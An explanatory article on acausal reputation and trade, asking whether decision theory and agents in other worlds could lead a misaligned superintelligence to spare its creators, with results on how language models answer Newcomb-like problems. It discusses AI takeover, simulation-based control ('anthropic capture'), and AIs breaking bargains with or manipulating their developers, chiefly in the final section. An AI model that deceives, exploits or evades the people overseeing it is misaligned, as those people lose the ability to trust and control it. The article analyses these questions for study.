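# Acausal reputation: whether agents in other possible worlds could give a superintelligence reason to spare its creators

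## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Acausal reputation is the treatment an agent gets from others who never observe it but infer its policy by reasoning about how it decides. Since 2007 a small number of writers have applied the idea to a misaligned superintelligence, an AI that is far more capable than humans and has goals its makers did not intend. Once such an AI has taken over its world, nobody there can punish or reward it. These writers argue that it would still have a selfish reason to leave its creators alive, because agents in other worlds can work out what it would do and will treat it accordingly. Most of the debate has taken place in forum posts and comments, and critics dispute nearly every step of the argument.

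The stock example is an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as it can. The goal is deliberately unrelated to humans, so the AI neither likes nor hates them and treats them in whatever way yields the most paperclips. In the essay *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) gives two reasons an AI might kill everybody. Humans could try to switch it off, and it could use their atoms. The first reason fades once the AI has won, but the second never fully does, because leaving Earth to humans means forgoing a planet's worth of paperclips. That loss is tiny compared with what a superintelligence could make elsewhere, but an AI with no reason to accept it will take the planet.

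Agents in other possible worlds might give a superintelligence a reason it otherwise lacks to spare its creators, by rewarding it for doing so. To spare them, the AI would only have to leave them alive and free with at least a small share of resources after its takeover, and it would keep control of everything else.

### Reputation with nobody watching

Ordinary reputation works through cause and effect. A shopkeeper sells bad meat, a customer falls ill and tells the neighbours, and the neighbours buy elsewhere. This requires someone who learns of the act and can later withhold something the shopkeeper wants. A trader who passes through town only once has much less to lose. The paperclip AI has even less, because the only witnesses are the people it is deciding whether to kill. It could eventually meet aliens who might ask what became of its makers, but that would still be ordinary reputation,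 with a very long delay. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), a defence of the argument, David Matolcsi guesses that the nearest expanding civilisation is at least 100 million light years away, because if such civilisations were more common, one would have conquered Earth by now.

Acausal reputation doesn't require anyone to observe what the AI does. Suppose a rich civilisation exists somewhere the AI can never reach. Its researchers study what kinds of AI young civilisations tend to build, how those AIs reason, and what each would do after winning. If they conclude that an AI would spare its creators, they make some paperclips in their own world as a reward, and otherwise they make none. The AI can work out that somebody is probably doing this, but no message passes in either direction, and it never learns whether anyone made the paperclips.

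The AI gains nothing from secrecy in this arrangement, because the researchers are assessing its policy, which includes whether it would kill its creators when nobody is looking. Cheating at the last minute does not help either. LessWrong's *Acausal trade*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site about rationality and AI, points out that a sufficiently good predictor would foresee the late change of mind too.

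Unlike the shopkeeper, though, the AI cannot build up a good name through years of decent conduct or repair one after a misunderstanding. Its acausal reputation depends entirely on how well the distant civilisation infers what it is like, and if that civilisation misreads it, the AI cannot correct the mistake. The LessWrong entry lists reputation, meaning the ordinary kind, with retaliation and outside enforcement among the things that agents in this position "cannot count on".

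### Trade between strangers who cannot meet

Acausal trade is a mutually beneficial exchange between agents who cannot communicate. Each does its part because it predicts that the other will. The entry *Acausal trade* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, reasonably describes the idea as "speculative".

LessWrong illustrates the idea with two agents, one that values time above everything and one that values space above everything. Suppose the first is in a vast universe that will soon end, and the second is in a small universe that will last. Each can produce either 1 unit of what it wants or 10 units of what the other wants.

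Each agent ends up with 1 if both look after themselves and 10 if both work for the other. But whatever the space-lover does, the time-lover gains 1 unit by keeping its universe for itself. It gets 11 instead of 10 if the space-lover works for it, and 1 instead of 0 if the space-lover doesn't. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents who each take the individually better option both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

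The way out is through prediction. Let p be the probability that the space-lover helps if the time-lover is the sort of agent that helps, and q the probability that it helps if the time-lover is not. The time-lover then expects 10p units from helping and 1 + 10q from keeping everything, so helping pays when

p − q > 1/10.

The space-lover need not be a perfect predictor. It only has to be modestly more likely to help if the time-lover helps in return, because the time-lover gains much more from being helped than it gives up by helping. If the space-lover helps everyone out of kindness, p and q are both 1, and the time-lover does best to accept the help and return nothing.

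An earlier form of this reasoning is Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality". Hofstadter imagined twenty players deciding separately whether to ask for a billion dollars, which the organisers hand over only if exactly one player asks. Players who expect the others to reason as they do should each ask with probability 1/20, which gives about a 38 per cent chance that somebody wins. Gary Drescher developed the idea for identical or similar agents, each of which can infer the other's behaviour from its own. Acausal trade does not require this similarity. The partners may have different goals and designs, and neither has to know that the other exists. Each estimates how likely such a partner is to exist and scales its effort in proportion.

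The scheme needs a third party when it is applied to a conquered Earth. According to LessWrong, trade of this sort works only if the weaker side can do something worthwhile for the stronger, and defeated humans have nothing that the AI could not take. The third party is another world whose inhabitants give resources to AIs they predict would spare their creators. The AI leaves Earth alone, the inhabitants of the other world make paperclips there, and the humans who benefit contribute nothing.

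Both traders must therefore care about places they will never see. The view on LessWrong is that this is unremarkable for the paying side, since people already care about suffering in faraway countries and in the distant past. For the AI, it is an assumption about its goal. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, must also value paperclips in universes it can't reach.

### Which other worlds

"Other world" covers several different things in this literature, and the differences affect who might pay and how much the payment is worth.

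Under the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, history splits whenever a quantum event could go more than one way, and each resulting history is a branch. Branches that split from ours recently contain many of the same people working on the same AI projects. In some of them the work may have gone well, so their inhabitants are the obvious candidates to offer an AI in another branch something it wants in exchange for sparing the humans there. Branches also differ in measure, the weight a world or branch gets when someone adds up outcomes over many worlds. If an AI wants paperclips, a planet of them in a branch with a thousandth of the measure of its own counts as much as a thousandth of a planet in its own branch.

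Believing in regions beyond our horizon requires no particular view of quantum theory. Space is expanding, so light leaving sufficiently distant galaxies today will never reach us, and a civilisation there is as cut off from Earth as one in another branch. Its members would mostly be aliens, who may or may not care what happens to humans. The physicist Max Tegmark proposed a more exotic possibility, that every mathematical structure exists physically, so worlds with quite different laws are as real as this one. Agents there could have immense resources, but it is much less clear how much weight they deserve or how anyone here would guess what they want.

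The case is different if the AI is in a simulation, because the people running it can watch what the AI does. When they reward it, they are responding in the ordinary way to behaviour they have seen. The acausal part concerns the AI in an unsimulated world. Nobody is watching that AI, and it cannot tell its position from that of its simulated double. Matolcsi thinks that the simulation proposal and the trade between worlds are basically the same thing, and finds simulations less confusing to think about.

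Some of the discussion extends to worlds that never exist. An AI might consider what a successful humanity would have done, even if it were certain that humanity was always going to fail. Nothing in such a world produces real paperclips, so it can affect the AI's choice only if the AI is updateless, meaning that it chooses the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it was in. On LessWrong, these are called "impossible possible worlds" and treated as a model for probability distributions, which is more cautious than treating them as places.

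### How the argument developed

The simulation version came first, in 2007, when Rolf Nelson promised on the SL4 mailing list that if a friendly AI ever arrived, he would have it run copies of the hostile AI that might have arisen instead and switch off any copy that set out to destroy humanity. Turchin quotes Nelson's forecast of success "with low (but non-zero!) probability". Nelson kept a blog on the plan and its weak points, including the list *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), and noted there that the philosopher Adam Elga had reached a similar conclusion in 2004 about a human villain, Dr. Evil, without being "entirely comfortable" with it. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea "anthropic capture" and discussed it briefly in the book *Superintelligence*. A reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 13*, lists it among methods for controlling what an AI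 can do, alongside keeping the AI in a box. In 2016 Bostrom made a related proposal, which Turchin describes, to give an AI a goal that would make it follow the lead of hypothetical AIs elsewhere in the multiverse. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued against all such hopes in 2022, saying, in Matolcsi's summary, that decision theory is not going to save us and that clever simulation arguments will not fool a superintelligence. Matolcsi replied in 2024 with a specific proposal that humanity, if it succeeds, should give ten planets to each simulated AI that leaves its humans alone on one planet.

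### The six premises

The argument has six premises, whichever kind of world the payers live in.

1. The AI treats distant agents' responses as depending on its choice.
2. Those responses do vary with whether it spares its creators.
3. Some agents with resources want creators spared and will pay for it.
4. They pay in something the AI values, wherever they deliver it.
5. Each side can predict the other well enough.
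6. The payment exceeds the cost of sparing and beats rival offers.

The arithmetic is the same as for the time-lover and the space-lover. Write c for what the AI gives up by sparing and g for the payment, both in paperclips and both weighted by measure. If p is the probability of payment when the AI's policy is to spare, and q the probability when it is not, sparing pays when

(p − q) × g > c,

provided that nobody offers more for doing something else with the humans or their planet. At ten planets for one, in worlds of equal measure, the gap between p and q has to exceed a tenth. If the paying worlds have only a thousandth of the AI's measure, ten planets there are worth a hundredth of a planet here, and no amount of predictive skill rescues the deal. The payers would have to offer more than a thousand planets.

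An AI that maximises expected paperclips does not have to be convinced of any premise if there is a small chance of a large enough reward. This is the main point in the argument's favour, because sparing one planet would take few of the AI's resources. But those who would provide the reward have limited resources and limited interest. Nelson's *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* includes the possibilities that nobody bothers to carry out the scheme after a good outcome, even if it would take few resources, and that any departure from the AI's plans uses up some minimum amount of resources, larger than what humans would be willing to give in return.

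Premises 1 and 2 are easy to confuse. Premise 1 concerns how the AI reasons, and premise 2 concerns whether the distant agents behave as that reasoning assumes. A civilisation that makes paperclips for every AI it can imagine, out of general goodwill, satisfies premises 3 and 4 but gives no AI a reason to spare anyone. The same is true of a civilisation that predicts each AI perfectly but ignores the prediction, so the accuracy in premise 5 matters only if the civilisation acts on its predictions.

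Some people have publicly promised to pay, which gives premise 3 some direct but thin evidence. Matolcsi wrote mainly so that a future AI would find such a promise and take it as a sign of what more successful civilisations do. Nelson's *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* warns of a "credibility gap", in which promises made before anyone has the power to keep them turn out to have no effect on what people do later. Still, premise 3 does not require these particular people, or most people, to pay. A small minority with a few planets to spare would be enough to start with.

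Premise 4 depends on what the AI wants. If it values paperclips wherever they exist, it can benefit from paperclips made in another branch. An AI that wants only to protect its own reward signal gains nothing from a gift there, although someone simulating it could offer to keep it running.

Most of the other premises matter only if Premise 1 holds. Unless it suspects that it is in a simulation, an AI that counts only the effects its actions cause will conclude that sparing humans produces no extra paperclips anywhere, however many civilisations would reward it for doing so.

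## Which decision theories the argument needs

A decision theory is a rule for ranking an agent's options, given what the agent believes and wants. Two AIs could agree on every fact about distant civilisations and want paperclips equally, yet treat their creators differently because they use different decision theories. Philosophers usually use puzzles about predictors to compare these rules. The paperclip AI faces a puzzle of this kind, with planets at stake instead of dollars.

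### Newcomb's problem

Suppose you face two boxes, a transparent one that contains $1,000 and an opaque one that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already guessed your choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected you to leave the $1,000. Robert Nozick first published the problem in 1969. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts his argument that two seemingly valid lines of reasoning lead to opposite answers.

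An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best causal effects. The million is either in the box or not, and nothing the agent does now can change that. If the agent assigns probability b to the million being there, taking one box has an expected value of b × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever b is, so the agent takes both.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about the whole world. Taking one box is good news, because it suggests that the predictor foresaw it. Suppose the predictor is right with probability a, whichever choice the agent makes. One box is then worth a × $1,000,000, and two boxes are worth $1,000 plus (1 − a) × $1,000,000. One box is better when

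a × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − a) × 1,000,000,

which simplifies to

2a − 1 > 1,000 / 1,000,000, or a > 0.5005.

The predictor only has to be right 50.05 per cent of the time, barely better than a coin toss, because one prize is a thousand times the other. If the opaque box could hold only $1,001, the predictor would have to be right more than 99.95 per cent of the time.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write both theories in one notation. Let K stand for the facts that the agent's act A cannot influence, C for the facts that it can, and u for how much the agent likes the result. Then the value of A is

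EDT: Σ_K Pr(K | A) Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) u(K, C, A)

CDT: Σ_K Pr(K) Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) u(K, C, A).

The only difference is in the first probability. An EDT agent uses the probability of the fixed facts given that it performs A, while a CDT agent uses their unconditional probability. In Newcomb's problem, the fixed facts include the contents of the opaque box.

Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, favours taking one box for a different reason. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts that procedure. Two calculators given the same sum show the same answer although neither affects the other, and an FDT agent thinks of itself and the predictor's model of it in much the same way. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that FDT is structurally very close to CDT. The formula is the same, but K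 contains only what the procedure cannot influence, which excludes the predictor's guess. FDT belongs to a family of similar theories called logical decision theory (LDT).

EDT and LDT differ when a correlation does not run through the decision procedure. In the smoking lesion problem, a gene causes both a tendency to smoke and lung cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. A naive EDT agent who would enjoy smoking abstains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the gene. CDT and FDT agents smoke, because neither the act nor the decision procedure affects the gene.

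Nobody has settled which answer to Newcomb's problem is right. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, cited in *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, a forum post about language models, the largest group, about 39 per cent, chose both boxes. The post also quotes Nozick's recollection that almost everybody he asked found the answer obvious, but that they divided almost evenly over what it was. Some philosophers dismiss the problem as science fiction, but *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) presents scenarios meant to show that it could really arise. Whether it could arise matters less here, because premise 5 of the argument for sparing already assumes a civilisation that can predict the AI.

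### The same choice with planets

For the paperclip AI, Earth is like the transparent box in Newcomb's problem, because the AI can be certain of getting it. The opaque box is whatever a distant civilisation may have made on the AI's behalf, which depends on whether that civilisation expected the AI to leave Earth alone.

An EDT agent follows the inequality that the six premises led to. With c as the cost of sparing, g as the payment, and p and q as the chances of payment if it spares its creators and if it does not, it spares when

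(p − q) × g > c.

An LDT agent uses the same inequality but takes p and q to be the probabilities of payment if its decision procedure were to output "spare" and "kill" respectively. A CDT agent treats the payment as a fixed fact that has the same probability whatever it does, so the bracket is zero and no payment is large enough.

Suppose sparing Earth costs the AI c = 1 planet and the payment for sparing it is g = 10 planets. The AI thinks there is an even chance that a payer exists, and that a payer would predict it correctly 70 per cent of the time. The probability of payment is then p = 0.35 if the AI spares and q = 0.15 if it kills. An EDT agent expects 3.5 planets from sparing and 2.5 from killing (1.5 in expected payment plus Earth itself), so it spares. A CDT agent with the same evidence might put the overall chance of payment at 0.25. It would then expect 2.5 planets from sparing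 and 3.5 from killing, so it would kill.

The accuracy an EDT agent requires depends on how likely it thinks the payer is to exist. At ten planets for one, the threshold is 55 per cent if the payer certainly exists, 60 per cent if there is an even chance that it does, and 75 per cent if there is one chance in five. At one chance in ten, the AI only breaks even if the payer predicts perfectly. Doubts about whether the payer exists can therefore matter more than doubts about how well it predicts.

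EDT and LDT agents can also disagree about sparing, for the same reason they disagree about smoking. Suppose cautious civilisations tend both to build AIs that spare people and to live in regions where payers are common. Sparing would then be evidence of payment even if no payer had considered this AI's reasoning. A naive EDT agent would treat that evidence as a reason to spare people, but an LDT agent would ignore it, because its decision procedure has no bearing on where payers live. The argument works for LDT agents only if a payer's prediction depends on how they decide.

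No decision theory can supply the interest in distant paperclips that the argument requires. If w is how much the AI values a planet of paperclips in the payer's world relative to one in its own, the condition becomes

(p − q) × w × g > c.

An AI that cares only about its own world has w = 0 and kills its creators under every decision theory. With w = 0.05, ten distant planets are worth half a local one, so the AI would refuse the deal even if it were certain to receive the ten planets.

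The inequality includes the chance of payment but does not depend on how the payers predict the AI's behavior. Ryan Greenblatt pointed this out in a comment on Matolcsi's proposal. If an AI follows EDT or an updateless theory and its values are roughly linear, so that ten planets are worth about ten times as much to it as one, the payers only have to predict it accurately, not simulate it. Predicting it without a simulation also avoids the moral problem of creating simulated AIs that might be sentient.

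Matolcsi partly agreed but preferred not to rely on the AI having a sensible decision theory. An AI that has just taken over the world may not be perfectly rational, and he wanted an offer that would appeal to as many kinds of AI as possible. Simulations take more work for those making the offer, but they could influence some AIs that prediction alone would not, such as a CDT agent that suspects it is in a simulation.

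### When the agent knows too much

In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, the agent knows what the predictor did before choosing, whereas in Newcomb's problem the agent doesn't know what is in the opaque box. You are dying in the desert, and a selfish driver who is very good at reading people will take you to the city only if he expects you to pay him there. He takes you. You are now safe, standing at a cash machine, and have to decide whether to withdraw $10,000 for him.

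A CDT agent keeps the money, because paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. An ordinary EDT agent also keeps it, because it already knows it has been rescued and paying would give it no further evidence of that. A driver who read either agent correctly would therefore have left it to die in the desert. An LDT agent pays. Its defenders reason that, insofar as the driver judged correctly, no non-payer reaches the cash machine, so the alternative to paying is death. The natural reply is that the hitchhiker is plainly in the city, and that a theory that requires it to imagine otherwise has the facts wrong.

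Ordinary EDT is enough for the usual version of the sparing argument because the AI never sees whether anyone has rewarded it. If it found out, p and q would be equal and an EDT agent would take Earth. Isaacs and Levinstein discuss a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. An EDT agent pays because it knows it would take both boxes after looking, and so expects the predictor would have left the opaque box empty. An EDT superintelligence could similarly have a reason not to look too closely at what distant civilisations have already done.

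Updateless agents do not have this difficulty, because they follow the policy that looked best beforehand, whatever they learn later. The usual test is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts you would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and you will never meet the predictor again.

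Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

After the coin lands tails, an agent who pays loses $100 and gains nothing. CDT agents and ordinary EDT agents refuse, while updateless agents pay. LDT's defenders generally want it to be updateless, but EDT can also be made updateless.

The same calculation shows how an updateless AI could be affected by worlds it knows to be unreal. Suppose the AI is certain that humanity was always going to fail, but success and failure looked equally likely before it knew this. If a successful humanity would have given it ten planets in return for sparing Earth, sparing was worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5 planets as a policy, and the AI leaves Earth alone even though it will never receive anything. It would do so only if the earlier chance of success was above one in eleven, since below that the expected gain is smaller than the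 expected loss. The same reasoning applies when the uncertainty is about a logical fact rather than a coin toss, and some insurance proposals depend on this case.

The argument needs much weaker assumptions if the successful branches are real, because they then contain real paperclips. An AI that values those paperclips and does not know whether it has been rewarded can spare its creators on ordinary evidential grounds. Under many-worlds physics, some versions of the argument therefore do not need updatelessness, the assumption that the fewest decision theories share.

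### Could a CDT agent change its own mind?

A CDT agent can see that its theory will cost it money. If it learns that a predictor will scan it next week, it should rewrite itself today as an agent that takes one box, because the rewrite will cause the favourable prediction. If the scan took place last week, a rewrite gains it nothing. The rewritten agent therefore cooperates only with predictors that the rewrite can influence, and it still takes both boxes when the scan came before the rewrite.

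This is little help to the creators of a superintelligence. A civilisation beyond the cosmic horizon can never be affected by a rewrite on Earth, however early it happens. The inhabitants of another branch can study the rewritten AI only if their branch splits off after the rewrite. But the most obvious candidates to reward the AI are in branches where the AI project went well, and those branches would normally have split off before there was a misaligned AI to do any rewriting.

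The forum post *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* uses the same distinction to question whether successful AIs would tend to follow acausal theories, such as EDT and LDT, which give weight to more than an act's causal effects. Advocates often argue that competition should favour one-boxers because they end up richer. The post replies that a CDT agent can get the same advantages by making commitments wherever others will notice them, and that paying in a counterfactual mugging it had no chance to prepare for just leaves an agent poorer. A commenter objected that a CDT agent would want to commit broadly in advance to paying in such cases, which would effectively make it an LDT agent. The author answered that selection favours agents whom others treat better after observing them, so it doesn't favour acting on a commitment the agent would have wanted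 to make when nobody was there to be influenced by it.

An AI competing with other AIs on Earth might well learn to keep its promises, because its rivals can see when it breaks them. Acausal reputation is different, because an AI that spares its creators for a benefit in another world gives up a planet and gains no resources in this one. Competition probably weakens that habit, if it has any effect on it. An AI could still adopt an acausal decision theory because its training data favoured one or because it found the arguments convincing.

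The post also cites results on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under certain assumptions, some of these methods can settle only on policies that take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An AI developer could therefore unintentionally train a CDT agent.

### Objections to EDT and LDT

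Isaacs and Levinstein believe that EDT is wrong, although they do not think Newcomb's problem shows it. Their own case involves a prisoner, John, whose captors toss a fair coin. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. He goes through two rounds in a cell. In each, a light that is right nine times out of ten shows red to indicate torture or green to indicate release. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round, regardless of the coin. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice on seeing red.

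When John sees a red light, the chance that he will be tortured is 90 per cent if he is someone who doesn't pay. If he is someone who does pay, he might be in the second round and looking at a light he rigged himself, so the red light is weaker evidence that he will be tortured. In a version that avoids some disputes about memory loss, the chance falls to about 87 per cent. An EDT agent pays to get this lower chance. But paying only makes the light less informative. The coin has already landed, and people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't.

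The case counts against EDT as a general theory, but it does not show that sparing is a similar mistake. If distant agents do base their rewards on accurate predictions, AIs that spare their creators end up with more paperclips across all worlds than AIs that kill them, whereas John's dollar brings no comparable gain. The case could still endanger the creators indirectly, because an AI that finds it convincing may abandon EDT for CDT, under which it kills them. It might instead adopt FDT, under which it may still spare them.

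EDT also faces a problem that could get worse as an AI understands itself better. According to the "tickle defence", which Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s, a predictor bases its guess on an agent's beliefs and desires, which the agent can notice before it acts. Once it has, the act tells it nothing more about the prediction, so even an EDT agent takes both boxes. Isaacs and Levinstein think it is unclear whether this defence works in Newcomb's problem. If it does, a superintelligence that can inspect its own inclinations in detail may find that p and q are nearly equal, and take Earth for the same reason a CDT agent would.

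LDT does not depend on this kind of evidence, but critics find it counterintuitive and incomplete. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* presents objections he first made as a journal referee. In one example, you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and nobody else will ever know. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, and that not being blackmailed "isn't on the table". He stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so an FDT agent can end up in this position.

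His more technical complaint is that FDT requires an agent to imagine a mathematical falsehood. If its procedure outputs "spare", then asking what would happen if it output "kill" is like asking what would happen if seven were even. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false assumption, so the answer could be that the payer pays, that it doesn't, or both. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for answering such questions. The sparing inequality has the same problem, because when the AI spares, q under LDT is the probability of payment on the false supposition that its procedure outputs "kill". q is easy to estimate if the payer runs an exact copy of the AI. If the payer is an alien researcher who has studied a thousand roughly similar AIs, it is unclear how much of its opinion should change along with the imagined output.

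Schwarz also doubts that FDT agents do better. Among people a blackmailer has already approached, those who pay do better. FDT looks better only if one also counts the people whom blackmailers left alone, and he sees no neutral reason to prefer that comparison. He grants, however, that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* generalises the point. An agent would do best to take both boxes if a miracle could override its programming after the predictor had finished, but when real agents are compared by what they choose, one-boxers do better. On this view, there may be no further fact about which theory is correct, so greater intelligence may not lead an AI to EDT or LDT. One commenter was more hopeful and compared decision theory to the study of materials before modern chemistry, when people also had several partial models and no reason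 yet to expect a much better one.

### How language models answer

Whether premise 1 holds therefore depends partly on what kind of AI people build. Today's language models are the only AIs anyone can question, but they are not superintelligences, and what they recommend in a quiz may differ from what a later system would do if it controlled a planet.

Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors released a dataset of Newcomb-like questions in 2024. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports their finding that models with higher general ability scores and models with a better understanding of decision theory were both more likely to take one box. DTBench, the benchmark built on this work, contains 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about a model's own attitudes. Random guessing gets 40 per cent of the first group right, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Cooper,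 Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) found in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98 per cent of those questions right. Leading models can thus work out what each theory recommends, but it remains unclear which one they would follow.

Anthropic found the same link between capability and sympathy for EDT when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. When asked directly, the models often say they prefer FDT. In tests described in the research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose it 100 times out of 100. There is less evidence about updatelessness. Cooper, who checked the DTBench questions, went through 17 on which Opus 4.7 did not fully side with EDT. Ordinary EDT gave a different answer from updateless EDT and FDT on only two of them. On 13, all three theories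 agreed and the model still departed from their answer.

Small changes to a question can also reveal how a model reaches its answer. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports that seven leading models all took one box when asked about Newcomb's problem in early 2026. When the author reduced the $1 million prize to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. DeepSeek assumed a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time and calculated about $991 for one box against $1,010 for two, as an EDT agent should. Grok produced the same figures but still took one box. On the smoking lesion problem, every model that answered chose to smoke, which fits FDT better than naive EDT. The test was informal and used very few prompts, and the author warns that the wording may have affected the answers.

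Models are less consistent when they have to act. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 per cent. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80, and always cooperated at 100. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level and tended to reason that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent, then less as similarity rose further, until it stopped altogether.

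The researchers model this with a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the other player is to change its choice if the agent changes its own. The score plays the same role as p − q in the sparing inequality, and six of the models responded to it roughly as the argument requires. They were much worse at judging whether the score was meaningful. When Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. A model that cooperates because of a meaningless score might spare its creators for a bad reason, and might stop once it became capable enough to notice the mistake.

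Training can push a model the other way, toward causal decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 played against copies of itself. Mutual cooperation earned each copy 1 point and mutual defection earned 0. A copy that defected against a cooperator got 2 points, and the cooperator lost 1. The researchers sampled groups of answers, scored each answer by its average result against the others in its group, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If a share x of the others cooperates, cooperating earns 2x − 1 and defecting earns 2x. Defecting always earns one point more, so training reinforces it even though a group of cooperators scores higher than a group of defectors.

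After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that CDT is the correct decision theory, although nobody had trained it on philosophical questions. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved from CDT to EDT. The researchers used a deliberately simple set-up and do not know how large the effect would be in commercial training. The pressure towards CDT may be much weaker there, and developers might be able to undo it.

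## Why the creators cannot make the bargain themselves

The humans who build a superintelligence seem like its most natural trading partners. They want to live, and for a while they have something the AI wants, because they decide whether to release it. Suppose they would release it only if it was going to leave them a share of the universe. The AI would then be in the position of Parfit's hitchhiker, and if it were an LDT agent, it might leave them that share once released.

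Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2022 that the creators would get nothing even from an LDT agent. He objected to premise 2, that the other side's response varies with what the AI does. Humans cannot tell which AIs would keep such a bargain, so their decision to release one does not depend on whether it would.

### When LDT agents cooperate

LDT agents take one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, but Soares thinks it is a mistake to infer that they are good-natured. An LDT agent cooperates when that gets it more of what it wants, so a paperclip AI will honour a bargain with humans only if keeping it yields more paperclips than breaking it.

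He illustrates this with a parable about Omicron, the little sister of Omega (the predictor in Newcomb's problem). Omicron puts $1 million in one box and $1,000 in another. She tells an LDT agent that it can take either or both, and that she has already chosen whether to fill the first. The agent takes both, which surprises a CDT agent who thought LDT agents take one box. But Omicron didn't base her choice on a prediction. The million is there whatever the agent would do, so the agent gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind.

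An LDT agent in a prisoner's dilemma likewise defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock would "cooperate" with anyone.

The exception depends on whom else the agent expects to meet. Suppose a tenth of its opponents are rocks, and the rest cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with a rock. With the payoffs from the Kimi experiment, an agent that cooperates with everyone averages 1 point. An agent that exploits the rocks gets 2 points in a tenth of its games and 0 in the others, where its opponents defect, so it averages 0.2. An LDT agent would therefore cooperate even with the rocks. Exploiting them would average more than 1 point only if they made up more than half of the opponents.

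The exception works like acausal reputation, because the rocks cannot retaliate but other agents care how the AI would treat them. Soares accepts the logic but doubts that the universe is like this. A paperclip AI cares how many paperclips each group can offer, and humans who control whether it gets half the reachable universe can offer a great many, even though they cannot retaliate either. He doubts that many aliens would refuse on principle to deal with an AI that had exploited its makers, or that trade with those who refused would be worth half a universe. One commenter was less sure about the second point, because aliens whose goals were compatible with the AI's might have a great deal to offer it.

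### Releasing an AI on a guess

Suppose the humans ask for a share s of the universe. Let p be the probability that they release the AI if it would later keep the bargain, and q the probability that they release it if it would later break it. Keeping the bargain is worth p(1 − s) of a universe to the AI, and breaking it is worth q. An LDT agent keeps it when

p(1 − s) > q, or (p − q)/p > s.

The humans can get half the universe only if they are more than twice as likely to release an AI that would keep its word as one that would not.

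Soares imagines a developer who does not fully understand an AI but thinks it looks like an LDT agent. The developer puts the chance that it will hand over half the universe at 50 per cent. That is a quarter of the universe in expectation, which sounds better than waiting for a competitor to release something worse, so the developer releases it. But by the same reasoning, the developer would release every AI that looks like this one, including those that would break the bargain. Since breaking the bargain does not make the AI less likely to be released, it does best to keep everything and get twice as many paperclips.

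Humans may well be better than chance at telling safe AIs from dangerous ones, but that is not enough for a bargain. Developers who rejected nine out of ten dangerous designs would still have no bargain with the tenth if they would have released it regardless of what it was going to do.

MIRI's *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the humans to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000. If the car were picked at random, it would be worth buying when the chance that it works is above 80 per cent. But a clever salesman can tell who knows about cars, and he sells working ones to mechanics and broken ones to everyone else. An ignorant buyer can therefore learn very little from the share of working cars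 on the lot. An AI could likewise keep its bargains with agents that can check on it and break those it makes with humans.

The bargain assumes that the humans control the AI's release. Soares expects a superintelligence to hack or manipulate its way past them. Even if it could not, the decision would probably belong to an organisation that releases the AI because a competitor is close behind.

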